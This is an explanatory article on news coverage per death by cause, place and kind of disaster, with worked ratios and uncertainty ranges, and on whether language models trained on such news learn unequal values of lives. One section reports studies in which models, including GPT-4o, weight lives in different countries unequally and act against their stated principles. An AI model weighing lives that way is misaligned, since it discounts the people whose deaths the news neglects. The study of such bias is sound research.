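# News attention per death and what language models learn from it about the value of lives

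## What attention per death means and how it could reach a language model

Attention per death is the amount of news coverage that a disaster, disease or other cause of death receives, divided by the number of deaths the coverage concerns. Researchers measure coverage in stories, minutes of airtime or words. Attention per death varies enormously by cause, since an airline crash usually makes the news and an ordinary heart attack seldom does. It also varies by place. *Not all deaths are equal* (Our World in Data, 2017) reports an estimate that a disaster in Africa has to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe to get the same attention on American television.

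Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, including news. They could pick up this pattern in news coverage, and a model that did so might treat some lives as more important than others, even while stating that all lives count equally. The evidence on whether this happens is scattered across media economics, computational linguistics and AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems act on acceptable goals.

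### A worked example

In an invented example, an earthquake kills 200 people and a group of newspapers runs 100 stories about it, while a drought kills 8,000 people and the same newspapers run 40 stories. Attention per death is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 stories for the earthquake and 40 ÷ 8,000 = 0.005 stories for the drought. The earthquake gets only 2.5 times as many stories, but 100 times as much attention per death, because the drought killed 40 times as many people.

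The ratio does not explain why the newspapers chose as they did. The earthquake was sudden, may have struck a richer country, and killed far fewer people. The difference in size complicates the comparison because coverage does not usually grow in proportion to the death toll. If the drought had killed twice as many people, the newspapers would probably not have run twice as many stories, so very large disasters of any kind tend to have low attention per death.

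The equal-coverage casualty ratio avoids this problem. It is how many times more deaths one kind of disaster needs than another to have the same chance of coverage. It equals the ratio of attention per death only if coverage is proportional to deaths. Suppose the number of stories about a drought grows with the square root of its death toll. To get the earthquake's 100 stories rather than 40, the drought's toll would have to be 2.5² = 6.25 times as high, or 50,000. That is 250 times the earthquake's toll, while the ratio of attention per death was only 100. The 45-to-1 figure for Africa and Europe is an equal-coverage casualty ratio, so it does not mean that each European death got 45 times as much airtime.

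Other publications use similar measures. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) divides a cause's share of news coverage by its share of deaths. This equals attention per death divided by the average over all the causes in the comparison, so the ratios between causes are the same under both measures. Nemkova's *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) divides the number of news articles by the number of conflict events. This measure is less similar, because a protest in which nobody dies and a massacre each count as one event.

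### From training text to chatbot

Training text is the web pages, books and other writing from which a language model learns to predict words. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, carry out this process. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model gets the opening of a document, such as a book, news article or forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a book on the later stages, says pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and that laboratories gather 10 to 20 times more data than they use.

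A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and all it does is continue text. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a document listing office-holders might.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves, using example answers, ratings by people or other AI systems, and written principles. A model post-trained to follow requests is called an instruction-tuned model, and this is the kind nearly everyone uses in a chatbot. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* shows Tülu 3, an instruction-tuned model, answering the same prompt with a short reply that says Bush was president and gives the dates of his two terms.

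Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot's character comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters from human writing during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, which deaths the assistant treats as worth discussing may depend a good deal on the people who wrote the training text.

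### The chain from events to conduct

The hypothesis is that editors select only some deaths for coverage, and that this coverage influences disaster relief and also fills the web with text that reflects their selection. Language models trained on that text would then show the same skew in their behavior. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold.

**News selection.** Coverage has to depend on something besides the number of deaths, such as place, cause or drama. It can still depend on the death toll, and in practice it does. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025), a study of disasters and terrorist attacks across 128 countries, found that coverage correlated most strongly with the number of deaths and the economic characteristics of the affected countries. Fetzer and Garg (2025) also found that reporting on foreign disasters was strongly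 related to deaths. A model that learned only that deadlier disasters get more coverage would have learned something true and harmless.

**Relief.** This link in the chain requires news coverage to cause relief, which is hard to show because severe disasters attract both. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg addressed this problem by using events unrelated to need, such as the Olympic Games, that pushed disasters off the news. A model could absorb the pattern in the news even if coverage had no effect on aid. Relief still belongs in the chain because unequal attention already harms people at this step, and because relief produces writing of its own. Appeals, budgets and agency reports presumably accumulate where the money went.

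Language models train on news mixed with many other kinds of text, including medical journals, encyclopedias and mortality tables, and developers discard most of the text they collect. Both the mixing and the discarding could dilute the skew in news coverage of deaths. Fiction could deepen it, because novelists write about murder more often than kidney disease. Nemkova uses the volume of English-language coverage of a conflict as a proxy for the amount of training text about it, and acknowledges that this is an approximation.

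Attention per death can reach a language model through training only if the model learns from how often people mention things, as well as from what they assert about them. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), found "murdered" about four times as often as "breathed" in roughly a trillion words of web text. A program that only counted words would wrongly infer that people murder more often than they breathe. Language models do more than count, and one sentence stating that heart disease is the leading cause of death may correct for many crime reports. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), found that very large models overcame some reporting bias, at least for the typical colours of objects. According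 to a review of earlier work in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models overcome reporting bias to some extent but still tend to reflect the biases of their training text.

What a model learns in pretraining affects its conduct only if that learning survives post-training and changes an answer or decision that matters to someone. Developers can train directly for equal treatment, which might be enough to prevent any such effect. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models revert to tendencies from pretraining, and suggests that habits learned early may be hard to overwrite.

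Finding that a model's choices weight lives unequally would not be enough to confirm the chain, because the weights may come from other parts of the training text or from post-training. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated exchange rates between lives, meaning the number of lives in one group that a model's choices treat as equal to a given number in another. In GPT-4o's choices, American lives counted for less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives for less than Pakistani lives. One would not expect this order from a model that had learned the priorities of American television.

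### Beliefs, mentions and weights

"The model absorbed the skew" could mean any of three things, and they call for different remedies.

A model's estimates of how often people die from different causes may be skewed. Researchers can test this by asking it for death tolls and comparing its figures with the statistics. It may also mention some kinds of death more readily than others. For example, it might list earthquakes and terrorist attacks but no droughts when asked for the worst disasters of a decade. Or it may give lives unequal weight in a choice, so that it would save one person from a storm rather than several from hunger, even when the prompt states all the numbers.

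A model that weighs all lives equally can still make decisions that look unfair if it has false beliefs about how many people die from each cause. In a hypothetical country, storms kill 2,000 people a year and malnutrition kills 10,000. The government can pay for one programme, against either cause, and each would prevent a tenth of the deaths it targets, so the storm programme would save 200 lives and the malnutrition programme 1,000. Model A was trained on a lot of text about storms and estimates that they kill 15,000 people a year, while its figure for malnutrition is correct. It therefore calculates that the storm programme would save 1,500 lives and recommends it. If given the true tolls, it would recommend the malnutrition programme instead. It would also choose saving 101 people from hunger over saving 100 from a storm, because it gives each life the same weight.

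Model B has the correct death tolls but weights each storm death as heavily as six deaths from malnutrition. It compares 200 × 6 = 1,200 with 1,000 and also recommends the storm programme. Giving it the correct figures would not change its recommendation. In both cases the recommendation depends on the estimated number of deaths multiplied by the weight per death, and a single recommendation is not enough to separate the two. To measure the weight, an experimenter has to state the death tolls in the question.

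Some published results that look like bias against neglected places concern only what a model believes. Nemkova gave Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, only a country's name and a time period and asked whether deaths in its conflict would rise sharply. The model predicted a rise in all 210 test cases, which came from seven countries with little news coverage. Such a rise occurred in 53 of them. These forecasts are bad, and possibly dangerous for an aid agency, but they don't show how the model would weigh a life in Myanmar against a life in Israel.

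Readiness to mention is the easiest of the three to excuse. A model could know every death toll and weigh every life equally, yet still favor the deaths that newspapers cover most when someone asks it for examples. This gives readers a distorted picture, and it may also harm later models if the output ends up in their training text.

A model's actions can also fail to reflect its beliefs and the weight it gives to outcomes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separate a model's beliefs about its situation, its preferences over outcomes and the mechanism that turns both into an action. They observed a model navigating a small maze and describe three failures in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. No lives depended on the maze, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's values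 directly from its choices.

### Stated values and values implied by attention

These distinctions matter most to people who hope that a model trained on human writing will pick up acceptable values more or less on its own. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gave this about a 10% chance of working. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argued in a December 2025 talk that pretraining on so much human content plausibly makes human-like concepts of good and bad available to shape what AI systems want, but he also thought it plausible that their motives will turn out strange. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) goes further, arguing that models absorb values from the human textual record and that post-training then refines them. It concedes that models "inherit all of us", not just the best.

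Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model states in reply to general questions with the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases. Attention is weaker evidence of values than a choice, because someone who clicks on a story about a plane crash has not chosen one life over another. The values implied by attention are the ranking of lives that an observer would infer by treating coverage as a measure of concern, and that inference may be wrong.

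According to Gordon and Van Durme's account of reporting bias, people leave out what everyone expects and say more about what they value. A report on a forest fire gives the number of people killed but not the number of deer, because readers care more about people. But nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and Our World in Data argues that newspapers report little about it mainly because it is not new. Both reasons result in fewer words, so a language model that treated every omission as a sign of indifference would misrepresent the people whose writing it learned from.

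Pretraining rewards a language model for learning both the principle that all lives have equal worth, which helps it predict essays on human rights, and which deaths editors choose to cover, which helps it predict front pages. A direct question about equality resembles the essays, but a request to choose five crises for a minister's briefing is more like choosing stories for a front page. A model could therefore answer every direct question well and still favor the crises that newspapers favor when it does such work. However, the training text also includes decades of complaints that the news neglects distant famines, so a model that learned human norms well should have learned that many people consider the unequal coverage a fault.

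Experiments can test this, though the form of the question affects the result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the measured agreement between their stated and revealed values fell to around zero or below. Most earlier tests forced models to choose between two options. When there is one life on each side, the principle of equal worth implies the answer "equal", which a forced choice doesn't allow.

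## News coverage by cause of death

News selection is easier to measure by cause of death because governments already record what people die from, so researchers only have to count the articles. In October 2025, Our World in Data compared deaths in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. The comparison covers the 12 leading causes of death and adds drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism because the media cover them heavily. These 15 causes accounted for about three quarters of the country's 3.09 million deaths that year.

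The death counts come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which assigns each death one main cause. It does not track terrorism, so Our World in Data took that figure, 16 deaths, from the Global Terrorism Index. For coverage, its researchers searched Media Cloud, an open database of online news. According to their methodology, an article had to contain at least one term from a list for that cause, and related words had to appear within 1,000 words of each other. For diabetes, an article could meet the second condition by using "diabetes" and "insulin" within that distance. This condition was meant to exclude articles that mention a cause only in passing. The researchers also checked the results and adjusted the searches, excluding articles that contained "golf" from the search for strokes.

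The table gives the percentage of deaths and of news coverage for each cause, using data from Our World in Data's *Media Deaths Analysis*. The last column shows coverage in a Media Cloud collection of more than 200 American news sources.

| Cause | Deaths | New York Times | Washington Post | Fox News | 200+ outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Cancer | 26.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
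| Accidents | 7.8 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Stroke | 7.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Chronic lower respiratory diseases | 6.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 4.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Diabetes | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Kidney disease | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Liver disease | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| COVID-19 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Suicide | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
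| Influenza and pneumonia | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Drug overdose | 1.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Homicide | 1.0 | 41.9 | 45.9 | 52.4 | 44.1 |
| Terrorism | 0.0007 | 18.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and got about 7% of the coverage in each of the three outlets. Homicide and terrorism caused about 1% of the deaths and got around 60% of the coverage. The authors don't think coverage should match mortality exactly, but they would like it to be less skewed.

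### Attention per death for three causes

The same data include the number of New York Times articles, so attention per death is a simple division.

| Cause | US deaths in 2023 | New York Times articles | Articles per 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 680,981 | 436 | 0.64 |
| Homicide | about 22,400 | 6,469 | 289 |
| Terrorism | 16 | 2,813 | about 176,000 |

The newspaper ran one article for every 1,560 deaths from heart disease and one for every 3.5 homicides, so attention per death was about 450 times as high for homicide. It ran 176 articles for each death from terrorism, about 275,000 times the rate for heart disease.

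The terrorism figure is this large mainly because the article count is divided by only 16 deaths. If the newspaper had run the same 2,813 articles in a year with 160 deaths, the figure would be about 18 articles per death. In a year with no deaths, the ratio would be undefined, even though journalists would still write about trials, plots and foreign attacks.

Our World in Data reports that terrorism's share of New York Times coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, but this ratio is affected by rounding. The study's code rounds shares to three decimal places, which turns 0.0007% of deaths into 0.001%. Without the rounding, the ratio is about 26,000. In a post about the same study, Media Cloud says terrorism was over-represented by a factor of nearly 4,000.

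The article count also includes stories about terrorism anywhere in the world, while the 16 deaths all happened in the United States. In October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Its fighters took hostages, and "hostage" was one of the search terms. Adding only those deaths to the 16 would lower the figure from 176 articles per death to 2.3. That is still eight times the figure for homicide, but the published ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more a terrorism death matters to editors.

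Subtracting a cause's share of deaths from its share of coverage avoids dividing by a tiny number. In *Comparing Causes of Death and their Media Coverage in the United States*, Lambistos (2026) did this for the collection of more than 200 outlets. Terrorism's share of coverage exceeds its share of deaths by 8.9 percentage points, and the difference would still be 8.9 points if terrorism had killed ten times as many people. On this measure, homicide is the most over-covered cause, at 43 points above its share of deaths, and heart disease is the most under-covered, at 26 points below.

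### Two newspapers in 1975

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published the first well-known study of this kind in 1979. They used six months of 1975 issues of two local American newspapers, the Register-Guard and the Standard-Times. According to *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (Casolino, 2020), they recorded the number of reports, the number of deaths reported and the area of the printed text, and compared these with how often people died of each cause. The newspapers under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths.

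*Charting Death*, excerpted on the link-sharing site Seenthis, quotes the best-known result, that the newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases together, and that the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long as those reporting deaths from disease or accidents. Homicide therefore probably got more than six times as much printed space as disease.

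According to the same passage, disease killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. This looks about ten times too high for the country as a whole. In 2023 the ten diseases in the table killed about 90 times as many Americans as homicide did, and the homicide rate was higher in 1975 than in 2023. The article counts are more consistent with recent data. In 2023 the New York Times ran 2.2 times as many articles about homicide as about those ten diseases combined, which is close to the ratio Combs and Slovic found in very different newspapers.

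### Twenty-two years of coverage

*Death in the news* covers a much longer period. Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania, collected monthly US death counts for 14 mortality risks from 1999 to 2020 and searched major American news outlets for articles about them. The university's Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) gives the total as 823,406 articles.

Heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, homicide one for every three, and terrorism 36 for every death. Isch searched several outlets with different terms, so these levels can't be compared with those for the New York Times alone, but the ratios between causes can. Homicide got about 100 times as much attention per death as heart disease, compared with 450 times in the New York Times in 2023. For terrorism the ratio to heart disease was about 11,600, compared with 275,000. Isch's period includes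 the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, so the number of terrorism deaths is well above zero. The ratios in the two studies differ by a factor of four or five for homicide and more than 20 for terrorism.

Isch also found that coverage of a risk rises when it kills more people, but changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage of Alzheimer's disease followed a similar trend to its deaths, while coverage of cancer had no visible connection to cancer deaths. A low figure is unsurprising for chronic diseases, because their death tolls change slowly, while a celebrity's diagnosis or a new drug can increase coverage in any month.

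Isch also scored the tone of the articles from −10 (negative) to 10 (positive), and found that they described dramatic risks in more negative and threatening terms than chronic illnesses, which they described more neutrally. Vocabulary may explain part of this difference, since even a calmly written report of a murder contains words like "killed" and "victim".

Isch also labelled the kinds of prevention discussed in a sample of 1,540 articles, about 100 per risk. Articles about dramatic risks often discussed policy, such as gun laws. Those about chronic illness concentrated on technology or on what individuals can do, such as diet and exercise. Terrorism coverage focused on policy the most and diabetes coverage the least. A language model trained on such articles would therefore see dramatic death treated as a problem for governments to solve more often than chronic illness is.

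### Testing the counts

Keyword searches probably inflate the count of homicide articles. The search terms in the Our World in Data study include "shooting", "execution" and "killing". A report from the war in Ukraine would count as homicide coverage if it contained the word "killing" and used "violence" and "kill" within 1,000 words of each other. The methodology page describes false positives as similarly common for all causes, which seems doubtful for homicide in a year with major wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

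The heart disease count, by contrast, is probably too low. The search, as printed on the methodology page, contains "hease", presumably a typo for "disease", and "hypotension" (low blood pressure), where "hypertension" would make more sense. As printed, it would miss some articles that discuss heart disease without using any of the other listed terms.

These two problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but neither is big enough to remove it. Even if only a tenth of the 6,469 homicide articles were about homicide in the United States, and all 1,028 articles that mention a heart disease term even once counted as heart disease coverage, homicide would still get about 19 times as much attention per death as heart disease.

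Our World in Data also counted New York Times articles that mention a cause of death at least once, rather than several times. For most causes, this looser count includes at least twice as many articles. The share of coverage for homicide and terrorism falls from 60% to 48%. COVID-19's share doubles to 10.5%, because many articles about schools or the economy mention the pandemic once. Heart disease stays at 2.8%.

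The stricter rule removes many obituaries, which name a cause of death without discussing it. Removing them makes sense for measuring what newspapers discuss, but it is less obviously right for estimating what a language model learns from, since training data also includes passing mentions, and an obituary reports an actual death from cancer or stroke.

**Shares of coverage depend on which causes are included.** Homicide, terrorism and drug overdoses supply two thirds of the New York Times articles in the comparison, which includes them because they get a lot of coverage. Without these three causes, heart disease would have 8.7% of the coverage instead of 2.8%, and its share of deaths would be 3.5 times its share of coverage instead of 10 times. Attention per death for heart disease would stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer that measure to shares.

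The comparison also depends on how deaths are categorized. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) sorted deaths by underlying causes such as tobacco, poor diet and firearms. In its Media Cloud search, poor diet got the most coverage, with about 1.1 million mentions a year, although it is neither sudden nor violent. Tobacco got the least, about 169,000, despite causing nearly 16% of US deaths in 2017. The rankings by deaths and by coverage were essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.02. Results from a second database, Nexis Uni, did not fully agree with these. Many of the articles about diet are presumably not about death, which is a general problem with counting keywords. Our World in Data likewise counts articles about insulin prices as coverage of diabetes.

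**Other years.** Our World in Data published an earlier version of the study in 2019, covering Google searches as well as the New York Times and the Guardian. Its results for heart disease and violence were similar. It drew on a student project at the University of California, San Diego, which *Charting deaths reality vs reported* describes as an attempt to replicate Combs and Slovic with newer data. According to *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, heart disease got 2–3% of coverage, cancer 13–14% and violent deaths more than two thirds. The cancer figure is about three times the 4.1% found for the New York Times in 2023. The change may be real, but the two studies also used different methods, so the share for any single disease is not very reliable.

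Our World in Data repeated its analysis with global causes of death for 2021, the latest year available. COVID-19 dominated the news, yet homicide and terrorism were still heavily over-represented. Malaria and tuberculosis, which kill many people outside the United States, got almost no coverage.

**Other outlets.** Fox News gave more of its coverage to homicide than the New York Times did, and less to terrorism. Together the two causes took up 63% of coverage at Fox News, 60% at the New York Times and 58% at the Washington Post. They took up 53% in the larger collection, which gave more space to cancer and COVID-19. Political leaning evidently makes little difference to the overall pattern. This agreement does not validate the keywords, because the researchers used the same searches for every outlet and any fault in them would affect all the results in the same way.

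Death tolls seem to matter more when only diseases are compared. *Online health information*, a study of newspaper articles, supports an earlier suggestion that the diseases with the highest mortality get the most coverage. The 2023 data partly fit this pattern. Across the eight chronic diseases in the table, from heart disease to liver disease, the rank correlation between deaths and New York Times articles is about 0.76, where 1 means an identical order. Adding COVID-19 and influenza, which got far more coverage than their death tolls would predict, lowers it to about 0.1.

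## News coverage by place and kind of disaster

Eisensee and Strömberg studied whether American television news covered each of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between August 1968 and 2002. They searched an archive of the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. They used this measure instead of stories per death, which would be zero for nearly all the disasters because American television doesn't cover most disasters abroad.

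Eisensee and Strömberg took their list of disasters from EM-DAT, an international database maintained by a research centre in Brussels. An event qualifies if at least 10 people die, if at least 100 are injured, displaced or otherwise affected, or if it leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. They counted a disaster as covered if at least one story named both the country and the kind of disaster in its headline or summary. The story had to air between two days before the disaster began and 40 days after. The networks covered 12% of the disasters by this rule, and 85% of those appeared on the news on only one day.

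| Kind of disaster | Number | Share covered | Adjusted lead over food shortages (points) | Deaths needed to match one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 64 | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 59 | 2 |
| Fire | 129 | 14% | 49 | 12 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 30 | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 25 | 674 |
| Landslide | 310 | 7% | 23 | 882 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 19 | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 17 | 2,395 |
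| Cold wave | 114 | 6% | 15 | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 0 | 38,920 |

The adjusted lead is the percentage-point difference in the chance of coverage after allowing for the number of people killed and affected and for the country, year and month. The adjustment widens the differences, so higher death tolls do not explain why volcanoes and earthquakes get more coverage. Famines were among the least newsworthy natural disasters, although the economist Amartya Sen had argued in 1984 that the media would favour famines over everyday hunger because famines are more dramatic.

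### Deriving the casualty ratio

The last column of the table gives the equal-coverage casualty ratio, which comes from a regression in which the chance of coverage depends on the kind of disaster, the logarithm of its death toll and the other factors just listed. The chance rises by 0.0605 (the slope) for each unit of the natural logarithm of deaths. A tenfold increase in deaths therefore adds 0.0605 × ln(10) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, whether the toll goes from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. A doubling adds about 4 points.

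A volcanic eruption starts with a lead of 0.64 over a food shortage. If V is the number of deaths in the eruption and F the number in the food shortage, the two have the same chance of coverage when

0.64 + 0.0605 × ln(V) = 0.0605 × ln(F)

Rearranging gives ln(F ÷ V) = 0.64 ÷ 0.0605 = 10.58, so F ÷ V = exp(10.58), which is about 39,000. The published figure of 38,920 differs slightly because of rounding. The general formula is

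equal-coverage casualty ratio = exp(gap in chance of coverage ÷ slope on log deaths)

The gap between a volcano and a storm is 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. Dividing by the slope gives 5.62, and exp(5.62) is about 276, close to the published ratio of 280. This gap is a little more than half the gap between volcanoes and food shortages, but the ratio is about 140 times smaller because the ratio grows exponentially with the gap.

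The ratio for food shortages is huge partly because coverage barely responds to deaths. Coverage rises 14 points for each tenfold increase in deaths, so closing the 64-point gap with volcanoes takes 4.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 39,000. If coverage had responded twice as strongly to deaths, the ratio would have been the square root of that, about 200, even with the same preference for volcanoes. Networks that hardly cared about death tolls, with a slope of 0.005, and preferred volcanoes by only 5 points would have a ratio of exp(0.05 ÷ 0.005) = exp(10), or about 22,000. A ratio in the tens of thousands can therefore come from a strong preference for one kind of disaster or from near-indifference to death tolls, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratio alone.

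The formula also stops making sense for all but the smallest eruptions. The average eruption in the data killed 853 people, so a food shortage would have to kill about 33 million (853 × 38,920) to match its news coverage. The deadliest disaster of any kind in the data killed 1.3 million, and a food shortage would have to kill more than that to match an eruption that killed just 34 people.

### Africa, Europe and the rest

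The networks covered 18% of disasters in Europe, 18% in South and Central America, 13% in Asia, 4% in Africa and 3% in the Pacific. Some of this difference comes from the kinds of disaster in each place, since Africa has many droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore ran a second regression that adjusted for the kind of disaster as well as for deaths, people affected, year and month. After this adjustment, Asia was no longer ahead of Africa. Both were 21 percentage points behind Europe, while South and Central America was 6 points behind.

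In this regression, an African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European one to get the same news coverage, an Asian disaster 43 times as many and a Pacific disaster 91 times as many. The slope must have been about 0.055, slightly lower than before, because exp(0.21 ÷ 0.055) is about 45.

Both headline results differ between the paper's introduction and its table. The introduction gives a ratio of 40,000 for droughts, but the table gives 2,395 for droughts and the larger figure for food shortages. The introduction also compares Africa with Eastern Europe, at 40 to 1, while the table compares Africa with Europe as a whole. When Our World in Data popularised the study in 2017, it correctly gave the larger figure for food shortages but included no uncertainty range for either ratio.

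### How uncertain the ratios are

The range matters a lot here because the data include only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered just one of them (3%). Small errors in the estimated gaps also become large errors in the ratios, because the gap is in the exponent. The next table applies the published standard errors to four comparisons.

| Comparison | Ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
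| Food shortage against volcano | 39,000 | 500 to 3 million |
| Food shortage against earthquake | 17,000 | 670 to 440,000 |
| Storm against earthquake | 120 | 46 to 320 |
| Africa against Europe | 45 | 11 to 190 |

For Africa, for example, the gap of 0.21 has a standard error of 0.04, so its 95% range is about 0.13 to 0.29. Dividing both ends by 0.055 and taking exponentials gives 11 and 190. The range for food shortages and volcanoes assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. All four ranges treat the slope as exact, but it has a standard error of 0.004, which alone could move the first ratio anywhere between about 12,000 and 190,000.

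Even the low ends of the ranges are well above 1, so the networks did favour earthquakes over storms and Europe over Africa. But the figure of "about 40,000" is much less certain than it looks, and "between several hundred and a few million" would be fairer.

The standard errors also leave out measurement problems, some of which understate coverage of slow disasters in particular. A famine, unlike an earthquake, has no obvious starting date. If a famine first reached American television three months after its recorded start, it would count as uncovered, however much airtime it got later. The search keywords could also miss coverage. For an event that EM-DAT classed as a drought, the search required the word "drought", so a story that used only the word "famine" would not have counted.

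*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* tested this kind of keyword matching on English-language web news, against people's judgments of which articles were about each event. Searching only the titles found 48% of the relevant articles. Searching the titles and first three sentences, which is closer to what Eisensee and Strömberg did, found 78%, and 84% of the articles it returned were relevant. The results were far worse for some events. Television summaries are a different kind of text, so these error rates may not apply to them exactly.

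Missing death tolls are another weakness. EM-DAT had a usable death toll for 3,714 of the 5,212 disasters, and Eisensee and Strömberg treated a recorded zero as missing. Only 2,926 disasters had figures for both deaths and people affected, so the slope is estimated from little more than half of the sample.

### Competition for airtime

Disasters were also less likely to be covered when there was more competing news. Eisensee and Strömberg measured news pressure as the minutes a broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster. An extra 2.4 minutes lowered the chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points, roughly as much as halving the death toll would. A disaster during the Olympic Games was about 5 percentage points less likely to be covered. The two economists used these effects to test whether coverage influences relief, but the effects are small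 compared with those of a disaster's place and kind.

They also looked for "disaster fatigue", in which one disaster makes the media less interested in the next, and found the opposite. A disaster was around 7% more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same kind on another continent in the previous three days.

### News outlets in 123 countries

Eisensee and Strömberg's results describe one country's television in the last third of the twentieth century. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, used about 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, with at most five sources per country. The American sources were the New York Times, Fox News, Breitbart, NBC News and Fox Business. The 3,769 disasters again came from EM-DAT, but included technological accidents such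 as transport crashes.

Fetzer and Garg counted the articles each outlet published each day that mentioned each foreign country. They then estimated how much that number rose in the three days after a disaster there, compared with the surrounding days. Their method accounts for some outlets always writing more about some countries, and for days when a big story changes the news everywhere.

| Kind of disaster | Rise in foreign articles mentioning the country |
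|---|---|
| Earthquake | 7.4% |
| Technological accident | 2.9% |
| Wildfire | 2.1% |
| Storm | 1.3% |
| Flood, drought, extreme temperature | no reliable rise |

The order resembles the one for American television, with earthquakes far ahead of storms, and storms ahead of floods and droughts. It was also fairly consistent across the reporting countries. The result for droughts is weak because nobody can say on which day a drought began, so a rise in coverage in the three days after its official start would be surprising even if newspapers later covered the drought heavily. Eisensee and Strömberg's drought result has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Fetzer and Garg also tried a window of seven days on either side and found the same pattern, but a week is still short for a drought. Their finding on floods is more informative because most floods have a reasonably clear beginning.

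On average, coverage increased substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, which suggests that editors may apply something like a threshold to foreign disasters.

Ties between countries also affected coverage, mainly by changing how strongly it responded to deaths. Of the many ties Fetzer and Garg tested, the number of Facebook friendships between two countries, relative to their numbers of users, and the genetic similarity of their populations had much stronger effects than colonial history, trade, language and religion. According to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), a press release on the later version of the study, Fetzer takes genetic similarity as a sign of close personal ties with historical causes, such as the Irish emigration to America in the nineteenth century. He does not think editors respond to genetic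 similarity itself.

To show how much the ties affect coverage, Fetzer and Garg used a statistical model to predict coverage of imaginary storms. *Transnational Natural Disaster Reporting*, their interactive website, lets visitors do the same for other countries and disasters. It starts from a disaster with, for example, 100 deaths in one country and finds the number of deaths elsewhere that would produce a similar rise in coverage. In German media, the predicted rise is similar for a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh, about 43 in Italy or 62 in Mexico. In Indian media, a storm that kills 45 people in Bangladesh has a similar predicted effect to one that kills 100 in Italy or Mexico.

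This reversal means that the world's news has no single ranking of places, so a language model trained on German articles could learn a different ranking than a model trained on Indian articles.

The later version, published in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, seems to keep the main results. The University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026) repeats the 7.4% rise for earthquakes and the threshold of around 20 deaths, and the Bonn release repeats the comparison between Mexico and Bangladesh. However, the Warwick release gives the number of disasters as 3,769, while the Bonn release gives it as "over 2,600".

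### Why the ratios differ so much

The ratio is 45 for Africa and Europe but 2.3 for Bangladesh and Italy (100 ÷ 43). Most of this difference probably arises because the researchers measured different things.

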